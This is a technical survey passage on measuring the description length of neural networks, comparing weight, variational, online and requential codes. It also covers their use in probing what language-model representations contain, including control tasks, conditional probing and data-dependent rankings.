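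Important alien concepts would count against the principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with those people have. People will lack some of the machine's concepts, but can learn many of these with effort. A concept is alien if it affects the machine's behaviour and no explanation can make it comprehensible to people. A few minor alien concepts would refute neither form of the principle. But if most of a network's important behaviour depended on them, the weak form would be false, and in their view the field would face obstacles it couldn't overcome.

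Unfamiliar concepts are less of a problem. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing new words for the ones people need to learn. A new word is worth teaching if it shortens the total description. If teaching it takes 200 bits, and it then replaces a 60-bit phrase with a 10-bit one, four uses recover the 200 bits. A code that favours what people already find easy can therefore mislead, because it gives a long codeword to any representation built on an unfamiliar concept, even if a short lesson would have made that representation the simplest.

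Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and they leave it to others to define the class of complexity and to measure "most" of a network's behaviour. Without these, the principle is hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failed explanation on a lack of time or skill. Examples of networks that people have understood support it only weakly, since researchers tend to choose networks and behaviours that look tractable.

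A network without a short explanation isn't necessarily evidence against the principle. A network that has memorised a hundred million unrelated telephone numbers has no short faithful description, yet it contains nothing that people can't grasp. Much stronger evidence against the principle would be a part of a network that has a short, exact description and a confirmed effect on behaviour, if well-trained people with good tools and plenty of time still couldn't use that description to predict what the network does.

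## How is a description length computed for a neural network?

A rule written in English can be measured at eight bits per character. When the explaining model is a neural network, such as a small one trained to imitate a large one, there is no such text to measure, and its length can differ by a factor of thousands depending on the code used to describe it.

In all the codes below, a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, such as the digit pictures. Only the sender has the outputs, and uses a network to transmit them in as few bits as possible. In most of the experiments the outputs are human labels. If they are instead the answers of a target model M, the total is a two-part length for M's behaviour, and it includes the explaining network E.

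### Sending the weights

The most direct code sends each of the d weights as a 32-bit number, followed by the outputs:

L = 32d − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Here θ is the network's weights and p_θ(y|x) is the probability the network gives to output y for input x. Blier and Ollivier apply this to CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Listing the labels without a model takes 166,000 bits, while the weights of a million-parameter network take 32 million bits. By this count, hardly any modern network compresses its data.

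The count is so high because it doesn't depend on how much the network has learned. Suppose a billion-parameter network starts from random weights and trains on three examples. Its weights fill 32 billion bits, but anyone with the random seed, the training program and the three examples can rebuild it exactly, so it has a short description.

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of 2^b levels, which reduces the first term to bd bits. Pruning sets most weights to zero, so the sender transmits only the k that remain and their positions:

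L = bk + log₂ (number of ways to choose k of d positions) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

If pruning leaves 50,000 of a million weights, stored at 4 bits each, their values take 200,000 bits and their positions about 286,000. The total of about 486,000 bits is much smaller than before pruning and rounding, but still almost three times the length of a plain list of the CIFAR-10 labels. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Requential Coding* that the best rounding methods for language models reach 4 bits per weight or fewer with little damage. The length still grows in proportion to the number of weights, even if the network has learned very little.

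One can also shorten the description by training fewer numbers. The sender and receiver use a shared random seed to choose a starting point and a few random directions in the space of weights, and the sender transmits only how far to move in each direction. Blier and Ollivier calculate from earlier experiments that a small network needs 290 such numbers, or 9,280 bits, to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

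### The variational code

Some weights need many digits and others hardly any. The variational code lets training decide. The parties first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, instead of a single setting of the weights. A narrow β corresponds to a precise weight and a wide one to a rough weight:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)], where E[·] averages over weights θ drawn from β

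The KL divergence is the description length of the network, and the other term is the average surprisal of the outputs. Increasing β shortens the network's description but makes its predictions worse.

The bits-back argument explains why the network takes only KL(β‖α) bits. Suppose a weight has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely under α, and 64 of them work equally well. Naming one value takes 10 bits. But the sender can choose any of the 64, and can use the choice to convey 6 bits of an unrelated message. Once the receiver has decoded the outputs, they can repeat the training, find the same 64 values and read those 6 bits from the sender's choice. The net length is 4 bits, which is log₂(1,024/64), the KL divergence from β to α.

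Blier and Ollivier used this code to show the difference between fitting data and compressing it. Ordinary training can make a network memorise random labels perfectly. When they trained on random labels with the variational objective, the total description length settled at the length of a plain list of the labels, and the weights contained no information. With the true labels, the total was much shorter, and about half of it was in the weights.

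### The online code

The online code, also called prequential, never sends the weights. Both parties start with the same untrained network, training program and random seed. The sender transmits the first block of outputs without a model. Both parties train on that block, the sender uses the trained network to encode the next block, and so on:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ log₂ p_θ(s)(outputs in block s + 1)

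K is the number of possible outputs, t₁ is the size of the first block, and θ(s) is the weights after training on blocks 1 to s. At the end, the receiver has all the outputs and can build the trained network.

Suppose M outputs yes for every input that has a certain feature and no for all others. The explaining model E keeps one tally of outputs for inputs with the feature and another for inputs without it. E converts each tally into a probability with a formula from Grünwald and Roos, in which the probability of yes after k yeses in m cases is (k + ½)/(m + 1). The added half prevents a probability of zero. M produces 64 outputs, and half of the inputs in each block have the feature.

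| Block | Answers | Answers already seen | Probability of the right answer | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.900 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 0.944 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 0.971 | 1.4 |
| Total | 64 | | | 11.9 |

A plain list would take 64 bits. Encoding the whole list with the final tallies would take only 1.4 bits, so learning the rule took 10.5 of the 11.9 bits. Blier and Ollivier interpret these 10.5 bits as the amount of information the trained model contains about the data.

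The total also depends on how often E updates its tallies and on the order of the inputs, neither of which is a property of M. If E updates its tallies after every answer, the total drops to 6.7 bits. If the first block contains only inputs with the feature and the second only inputs without it, the total rises to 18.7 bits, because E has not yet tallied any answers for inputs without the feature when the second block begins. M's answers and E's final tallies are the same in all three cases.

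The formula also leaves out the network's design, its initial weights and the training program. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) points out that the combined length of the source code and the libraries it needs is an upper bound on the bits needed to describe them. Including this length stops anyone from hiding facts about the data in the program.

### What the codes give on image datasets

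Blier and Ollivier compared the codes in 2018. The lengths below are in thousands of bits, and accuracy is measured on new pictures. In rows marked "over", the length includes only the weights.

| Code | MNIST | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
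| Random directions | over 9.3 | 90% | over 93 | 70% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Online | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The online code was about a sixth as long as the variational code on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10. (Another table in the paper gives 22.2 for the variational code on MNIST.) The gap was surprising because variational training directly minimises the variational length, whereas the networks behind the online code were trained in the ordinary way. The cause remained unclear. The optimiser may have failed to find the best β, or the bell curves used for β may have been too simple. The prior seemed to matter less, since several priors gave similar results.

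Small networks gave the shortest descriptions with the variational code, while deep networks gave the shortest with the online code. Someone comparing a small network with a deep one could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which gives the shorter description, depending on the code.

The online lengths weren't minimal either. A large network predicts badly when it has seen few examples, and it needs many more to make up for those early losses. On CIFAR-10, the best network was already encoding new labels in fewer bits than the plain list after 1,000 pictures, but its running total didn't fall below the list's until about 5,000. Letting the sender switch between networks from block to block cut the total from 45,300 bits to 34,600. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) improved on the 2018 results by large margins. It kept training one network while replaying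 earlier examples, instead of restarting from random weights at each block.

### Why (d/2) log n fails

For many textbook models, theory predicts that all three codes (two-part, Bayesian and online) reach nearly the same length once the number of examples n is large:

L ≈ nH(Y|X) + (d/2) log₂ n

The first term is the randomness in the outputs, and the second is the length of the model. Because n examples determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n, more precision would be wasted, and each parameter takes ½ log₂ n bits. For a million weights and 60,000 pictures, the second term is 7.9 million bits. By comparison, the online code sends both MNIST's labels and a trained network in 4,100 bits.

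The formula assumes a "regular" model, in which different parameters always give different predictions and every small change to them has a measurable effect. Neural networks violate this assumption. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, and so does doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it. Statisticians call such models singular.

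Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extend MDL to singular models. They consider the volume V(ε) of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c and m are constants. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and its value around one particular trained network is the local learning coefficient. A larger region is easier to specify, so naming a setting within it takes about log(1/V(ε)) bits.

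Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is lowest when both are zero. If the loss rises as a² + b², the good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss rises as a² and b has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Dividing the tolerance ε by 100 adds 6.6 bits to the description length for the disc and 3.3 bits for the strip.

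With n examples, the best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code then exceeds the ideal length for the data by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded amount.

So λ replaces d/2. The two are equal for a regular model, and λ is smaller for a singular one. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly. A less formal argument suggests that rounding a network without raising its loss by more than ε takes about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

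They tested this connection on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. To estimate λ, they randomly varied the weights near their trained values, favouring low loss, and measured the average rise in loss. They also found the fewest rounding levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, a straight line fit the relationship between λ and this number of levels with an R² of about 0.98.

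This is encouraging, but the fit covers a selected range of checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, so some correlation would appear even if neither determined the other. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits (the logarithm of the number of levels), but the reported line is for the number of levels itself. The estimates of λ are also sensitive to their settings, and nobody knows the true values for large language models. The experiment supports λ as a guide to which checkpoints are easier to compress, but it doesn't establish how many bits a given network needs.

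### Epiplexity

The online code gives one length for the outputs and the network together. To find out how much structure there is to learn, we need the length of the network alone. Finzi and colleagues define it for an observer with limited computing time. Let X be a random dataset and consider every program P that can calculate probabilities for X, and draw samples, within T steps. The best program is the one that minimises the two-part length:

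P* = argmin over P of { length(P) + E[log₂ (1/P(X))] }

S_T(X) = length(P*)

H_T(X) = E[log₂ (1/P*(X))]

S_T is the epiplexity, or learnable structure, and H_T is the time-bounded entropy, or what still looks random. A list of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives the right probabilities. An endlessly repeated pattern has little of either.

Epiplexity can be high even when a very short program produced the data. In an elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity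 was low. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short to write down, but a model without time to run all the steps has to learn a longer set of shortcuts, as with the chess computer in the Game of Life.

#### The area under the loss curve

Finding P* directly is impossible in practice, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks and estimate each network's length. Their simpler estimate takes the online code and subtracts what the same data would cost with the final network:

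length ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ (1/Pᵢ(zᵢ)) − log₂ (1/P_final(zᵢ))]

Here zᵢ is the i-th training example and Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that example. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area under the curve and above the final loss. It is the 10.5 bits in the example with two tallies.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's loss on new examples instead, so that memorising the training set doesn't count as learning. They apply this to fine-tuning, to ask whether extra training teaches a model a new ability or brings out one it already had. The result is about zero for random labels if the final network still guesses evenly, and it can be negative if training makes predictions on new data worse.

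#### What it costs one model to learn another

The other estimate uses a teacher network, which only the sender has, and a student network, which both the sender and the receiver have. Both parties can generate the same numbered list of random samples from the student. The sender picks a sample from the list, using a rule that makes the chosen samples follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits its number. Both parties then train the student on that sample and repeat the process.

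If the teacher and student agree, the first sample on the list will do. If the teacher makes a certain output eight times as likely as the student does, the sender may have to look through about eight samples, and the number takes about 3 bits. The average per step is close to the KL divergence, so the student's total length is

length ≈ Σₜ KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)

where Qₜ is the teacher and Pₜ is the student at step t. Qiu and colleagues, who develop this "requential" code in full, show that the overhead is negligible with large batches.

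Suppose the teacher says yes with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.5. A sample from the teacher takes 0.53 bits to encode, compared with 1 bit under the online code. Once the student has also learned to say yes 90% of the time, further samples take almost no bits. The online code would still add 0.47 bits per answer, because it has to transmit the exact answers, including their randomness.

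If the teacher is the target model M and the student is E, each term is the expected KL divergence from M to E, which also measures how many bits E leaves unexplained. The sum of these terms over training is the description length of E, and the divergence at the end of training measures what E still fails to predict. The teacher can also be a series of networks that stay only slightly ahead of the student, which usually makes the code shorter. In both cases the code describes the student, so it describes M only as closely as the student imitates M.

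Qiu and colleagues tested the code on networks with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or image data. It needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the online code, whose total exceeded the size of the 32-bit weights. They also found that larger networks took fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the number of parameters rose a hundredfold. Larger networks learn more from each sample, so the sender has less to transmit. Ranking these networks by parameter count would therefore put them in the wrong order. Some of the advantage comes from the extra computation larger networks do during decoding, which the code length doesn't include.

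### How far to trust the numbers

Every valid code gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, but the bound can be very loose. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) tested a variational code on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. A network trained from random weights took 2.8 million bits to describe, while one built by hand took about 870 bits under the same code. Both were perfect on the training data, so training had failed to find a description about 3,000 times shorter. Someone who had only the trained network might have concluded that parity was a very complex task.

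Subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give a bound on the difference. Suppose the shortest description of some data and a network together is 1,000 bits, and the data take 900 bits once the network is known, so the network accounts for 100. Estimates of 1,050 and 1,080 bits, respectively, are both valid upper bounds, but their difference is −30. The area under the loss curve is a difference of this kind. The requential length is a valid upper bound, because the receiver can build the student from the message. Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve estimate was usually several times larger than the requential length, although the two ranked similar datasets in much the same order. They recommend the loss-curve estimate for rough comparisons, since it needs only an ordinary training run.

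The network with the shorter requential code isn't necessarily the simpler one, because the code's length depends on the teacher. If one network takes 5,000 bits and another takes 8,000, a better teacher might bring the second down to 4,000. The code also never gets shorter during training, so it still includes anything the student learned early and later forgot.

The training procedure also affects the description length. Donoway and colleagues point out that a higher learning rate may produce a better final network but worse predictions during training, and so a longer online code. They recommend using the same order of examples in every comparison, or averaging over several orders. The order of information within each example can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. With enough computing power, putting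 the position first gave higher epiplexity, although the games were the same.

To find a short description, one can try many seeds, block sizes and training settings and keep the shortest result. Identifying one option out of 1,000 adds only 10 bits, and the total is still a valid upper bound. When comparing two networks, one should use the same code and a similar amount of searching for both, and the difference should be much larger than the variation between seeds and orders. Even then, the comparison is only between the best descriptions found so far, and a better method could reverse the result.

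### What a short code implies about new data

A short description does guarantee something about predictions on new examples. If the code was fixed before anyone saw the data and describes a classifier in L bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where n is the number of training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the new data. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 1,000-bit classifier can do at most 6 percentage points worse on new data than in training. For a 10,000-bit classifier the limit is 19 points, and for a 100,000-bit classifier it is 59. Few short descriptions exist, so it's unlikely that one of them fits a large sample by luck. Qiu and colleagues used a related bound for language models with up to billions of parameters. With their code, the guarantee became tighter as models and datasets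 grew together.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study the prequential regret, a quantity that is easier to compute. It is the online code length minus the final network's loss on the training data. They prove that its average is at least the number of bits needed to tell a receiver what the weights have learned from the labels, when the receiver already has the inputs and knows which weights the training procedure tends to produce. The proof requires the network to give the training labels at least as much probability as someone could assign knowing only the inputs and the final weights. This condition can fail if the network fits badly or has memorised its labels, and nobody can check it directly for a real network.

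In their experiments, the regret predicted the gap between training and test performance well. Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the gap was 0.92, compared with 0.25 or less for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because the online code scores each block before the network trains on it, so the regret is largely a sum of losses on examples that were new to the network at the time. Among 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, three had a negative regret, which can't be a description length. All three fitted even their training data poorly.

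Yang and colleagues also derive a formal bound on test errors, but as stated it doesn't rule anything out, because it includes the bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set. Suppose a network is right on all m training examples and wrong on all n test examples. If there are C ways to choose n test examples from the m + n, a random split produces this result with probability 1/C. Even when the regret is zero, the bound excludes only results with a probability below δ/(2C), so it always allows the network to be wrong on every test example. The evidence that regret predicts generalisation therefore comes from the experiments, which covered one family of networks and two image datasets.

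A long code doesn't imply poor generalisation, because a shorter one may exist. The bounds cover only average performance on data from the same source as the training examples, so a short code doesn't guarantee good predictions on a different kind of input.

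## What does description length show about what a model's representations contain?

The codes in the previous section work for any labels, including facts about the text that a language model is processing. Suppose we want to know whether the model's activations at some layer (its representation of the text) contain the part of speech of each word. The usual method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations while the model's weights stay fixed. A high score may mean that the activations already distinguish nouns from verbs, or that the probe has learned to do so itself. If the activations merely identify each word, a flexible probe with enough training data can memorise each word's usual tag.

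### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise by giving it a second, meaningless task, called a control task. This task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Love" might always get the tag for adverbs, whether it is a noun or a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

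Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector at each of three layers. The vector at layer 0 depends only on the word, while those at layers 1 and 2 also depend on the rest of the sentence. From layer 1, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of English part-of-speech tags correctly and 71.2% of the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, was 4.5 points instead of 26. With ten hidden units, the probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 80.6% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest using selectivity to choose a probe's size and settings.

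A control task has to match the shortcut that the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will correct the model's answer when researchers insert it into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position can help predict them. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher by an average of about 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

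But random labels don't always isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that uses a learned prompt instead of a separate classifier. This probe predicted 74.48% of the random tags correctly, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that a representation can contain nothing relevant to random labels. The control task requires only the identity of each word, which most representations of text contain.

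### Voita and Titov's experiment

Researchers can use code length to score probes without first searching for the right probe size. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed ELMo on Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, with 45 possible tags and 950,028 words of training text. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a setting with low selectivity. They measured how many bits it takes to send all the tags to someone who already has ELMo's activations. They used two codes: the variational code, which includes a description of the probe's weights, and the online code, which trains the probe on growing portions of the data. A plain list of the tags takes about 5.2 million bits.

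| ELMo layer | Tags | Accuracy | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Random | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Random | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Random | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones. A random tag depends only on the word, which the layer-0 vector identifies, whereas the real tag of a word such as "love" also depends on the sentence. Yet the variational code for the random tags was 1.6 times as long as the code for the real tags. At layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than six points, but the code for the random tags was 5.5 times as long.

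Accuracy measures only how often the finished probe is right. The code length also includes either the bits needed to describe the probe's weights or the bits needed to encode early examples, when the probe still predicted badly. Variational training removed units the probe didn't need. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, or about 40,000 connections. The probe for the random tags kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units, or about 307,000 connections. A small probe is enough for the real tags because words with the same part of speech have something in common in ELMo's activations, so a rule learned from some words works for others. The random tags need a larger probe because one word's tag doesn't help predict another's.

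Some of this contrast comes from the control task itself. Suppose the text contains 40,000 different words and each random tag carries about 4 bits. Any code needs about 160,000 bits for the random tags, however good the representation is. A long control code therefore isn't enough to show that ELMo represents grammar. Comparing code lengths for the same labels under different representations gives better evidence, because the labels are equally random in each case. Between layers 0 and 1, accuracy on the real tags rises by only 3.8 points, but the code shrinks by almost half.

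Voita and Titov made the same kind of comparison between ELMo and a version with random weights above layer 0. They used seven sets of labels, including part-of-speech tags and phrase types (such as "noun phrase") on a different collection of text:

| Labels | Representation | Accuracy | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Layer 0 | 91.3% | 462 |
| Part of speech | Layer 1, random weights | 95.7% | 294 |
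| Part of speech | Layer 1, trained | 97.8% | 192 |
| Phrase type | Layer 0 | 75.9% | 1,149 |
| Phrase type | Layer 1, random weights | 77.6% | 1,081 |
| Phrase type | Layer 1, trained | 86.4% | 570 |

Even random layers pass on some information about neighbouring words. For parts of speech, a random layer 1 shortens the description length by 168 kilobits compared with layer 0, which is 62% of the 270 kilobits that the trained layer 1 saves. For phrase types, it saves 68 kilobits out of 579, or 12%. Training therefore accounts for most of the saving at layer 1 for phrase types, but less than half of it for parts of speech.

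The code lengths were also more stable than the accuracies. Across ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The probe on layer 1 was more accurate than the probe on layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but its code was clearly shorter with all five seeds.

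The two codes mostly agreed, whereas in Blier and Ollivier's experiments on images the variational code was much longer than the online code. Voita and Titov suggest that the earlier result may be due to the variational method used. One exception to the agreement was a task about whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At layer 2, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained network (55 against 65 kilobits).

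### Does a representation contain anything that the sentence doesn't?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the purpose of probing altogether. If a probe is meant to find out how much information a representation R contains about a tag T, the natural measure is their mutual information. The language model BERT computes R from the sentence S, so by the data processing inequality R can't contain more information about T than S does. And if no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover S from R, so R can't contain less either:

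I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The assumption is mild because two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same long list of real numbers. The result is the same for every model that satisfies the assumption, even one with random weights, and we know it before training any probe.

On this view, one should also use the best probe available, however complex it is. A probe's average surprisal is never below the true conditional entropy, so a probe that predicts better gives a closer estimate of it, whether or not the probe "learned the task itself". Pimentel and colleagues add that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language includes having memorised its words.

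Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show why probes do not measure mutual information in practice. In eleven languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. English part-of-speech tags had 3.61 bits of entropy, of which 0.23 remained given BERT's activations and 0.39 given fastText's vectors, so BERT's use of context supplied 0.16 bits. In Turkish, however, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. The true remaining entropy cannot be higher with BERT than with fastText, because BERT's activations also identify the word. They attribute such results to the difficulty of learning from a limited sample, and call for a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract information.

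In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the theorem but conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. A scheme that gives every sentence its own serial number preserves as much mutual information as BERT does, but it is little help in finding the nouns. The paper uses V-information instead, which allows BERT to add usable information by performing computations that the probe can't.

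Unlike V-information, code length includes the bits needed to specify the probe or learn it from examples. Researchers using code length still have to choose a family of probes, though Voita and Titov's results suggest this choice matters less.

#### Conditional probing

To measure what context adds, researchers usually probe a layer and the word vectors, then subtract the word vectors' score from the layer's. This can give the wrong answer when the two contain different information. Suppose a property has eight equally likely values, or 3 bits of entropy. The word vector reveals two of the bits and the layer reveals only the third. Subtraction gives 1 − 2 = −1 bit, even though the layer adds 1 bit to what the word vector reveals.

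Conditional probing trains one probe on the word vector B alone and another on B together with the layer's activations R. The difference between their average surprisals is

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

where Y is the property and V is the family of probes. In the example this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is exactly what the layer adds.

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes. For broad parts of speech, subtraction gave 0.20 bits at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers above its word vectors, subtraction made part-of-speech information appear to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information from context lasted much deeper into the network, and that the information that faded was already available in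 the word vectors. Using conditional probing instead of subtraction did not change the trends for names or sentiment.

In Voita and Titov's table, the code for the real tags is longer at layer 2 than at layer 1, but so is the code for the random tags, whose length measures how hard it is to recognise the word. Given these results, the real-tag code may be longer at layer 2 partly because words are harder to identify there, rather than because the layer contains less about grammar. Conditional probing would test this directly, and Hewitt and colleagues note that it would work with description length too.

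Neither measure shows that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which probes accurately predicted properties a model didn't need for its task. To find out whether ELMo uses part-of-speech information, a researcher would have to remove it from the activations and see whether the model's predictions change.

### Rankings that depend on the amount of data

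Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that both accuracy and code length depend on how many labelled examples the researcher has. A representation that is quick to learn from may score better than another on a small dataset but worse on a large one. In their example, a probe has to predict parity, meaning whether an odd number of certain switches are on. One representation gives the answer directly but is sometimes wrong. The other gives the state of every switch, so the probe can learn the exact rule from enough examples.

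Suppose there are 100 switches and the direct answer is wrong 10% of the time. With the direct answer, each label takes 0.47 bits, however many examples there are. With the switches, a probe that solves the equations for the rule needs 1 bit for each label that the earlier examples don't determine and none for the rest, which adds up to at most 100 bits. After 100 examples the totals are about 47 and 99 bits, so the direct answer looks better. The totals are equal at about 213 examples, and after 1,000 they are 469 and 100, so the switches look better even though neither representation has changed.

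Whitney and colleagues propose that the researcher first decide how good a predictor has to be. If L(i) is the average surprisal on new data after training on i examples, and ε is the highest acceptable value, the surplus description length is

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

The sum covers an unlimited supply of examples, but it stops growing once the predictor is good enough. If we accept a loss of 0.1 bits per label, the switches have a surplus of about 90 bits, while the direct answer has an infinite surplus because its loss never falls below 0.47 bits. If we accept 0.5 bits, the direct answer meets the threshold immediately and has no surplus, while the switches have about 50 bits. The ranking still depends on the threshold we choose, but that choice is now about what the predictor is for. Whitney and colleagues also propose a simpler measure, the number of examples needed to reach the accepted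 loss, ε.

The problem also arises with real data. Whitney and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with different amounts of data. With 461 examples, the online code was shortest at layer 0, 12% shorter than at layer 1. With 474,838, it was shortest at layer 1 and 76% longer at layer 0. On the small dataset, they could give only a lower bound on the surplus for all three layers, because no probe had reached the required surprisal of 0.1. On the large one, layer 2 had about 2.6 times the surplus of layer 1, and the probe on layer 0 still hadn't reached the threshold.

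If a researcher sets ε below the randomness that remains in the labels, every representation has an infinite surplus. Donoway and colleagues avoid choosing ε by subtracting the final network's surprisal on new examples instead. Their excess description length can be calculated for a training set of any size, but its value again depends on that size. The safest way to compare two representations is to report the whole curve of surprisal against the number of examples, which shows where their ranking reverses, if it does.

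### Using code length to score explanations

Researchers still use description-length probes. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies them to features of speech sounds, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies them to gender. Both papers report a "compression" score, but they calculate it differently. The first divides the length of the plain list by the length of the code, so a higher score means more compression. The second inverts that ratio, so a lower score means more compression.

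How short a code for control labels should be also depends on how the researcher assigns the labels. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time-series model, expects the code to be no shorter than a plain list of the labels. That is reasonable if every example gets a fresh random label, but it would be too strict if a word gets the same random label each time it occurs, because Voita and Titov's codes for such labels were 7 to 19 times shorter than a plain list. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the current consensus is that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control.

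In all these studies, the labels describe the input. Description length can test an explanation when the labels instead describe the model's behaviour and the probe sees only the explanation. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tests highlighting methods this way. These methods score each word of a text by its importance to the model's answer. In one example, a passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. The model can answer from the passage (Ankara) or from memory (Newport). If the highlights explain the answer, they should show which source the model used.

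Sun and colleagues gave a probe the five highest importance scores in the passage and had it predict the source. They measured the average number of bits per answer with an online code. They also estimated the mutual information between the scores and the source, but preferred not to rely on it alone because it is prone to overfitting. The tests covered five language models, from GPT2-XL to Qwen2.5-7B, and four methods:

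- Feature ablation replaces one word at a time with a blank and measures the effect on the answer.
- Integrated gradients adds up the answer's sensitivity to each word as the input changes gradually from blank to the real text.
- The attention method uses the weights of one influential attention head in the last layer. (An attention head is a component that moves information between words.)
- MechLight, their own method, uses the attention weights of whichever head most favours the model's answer over the rival answer.

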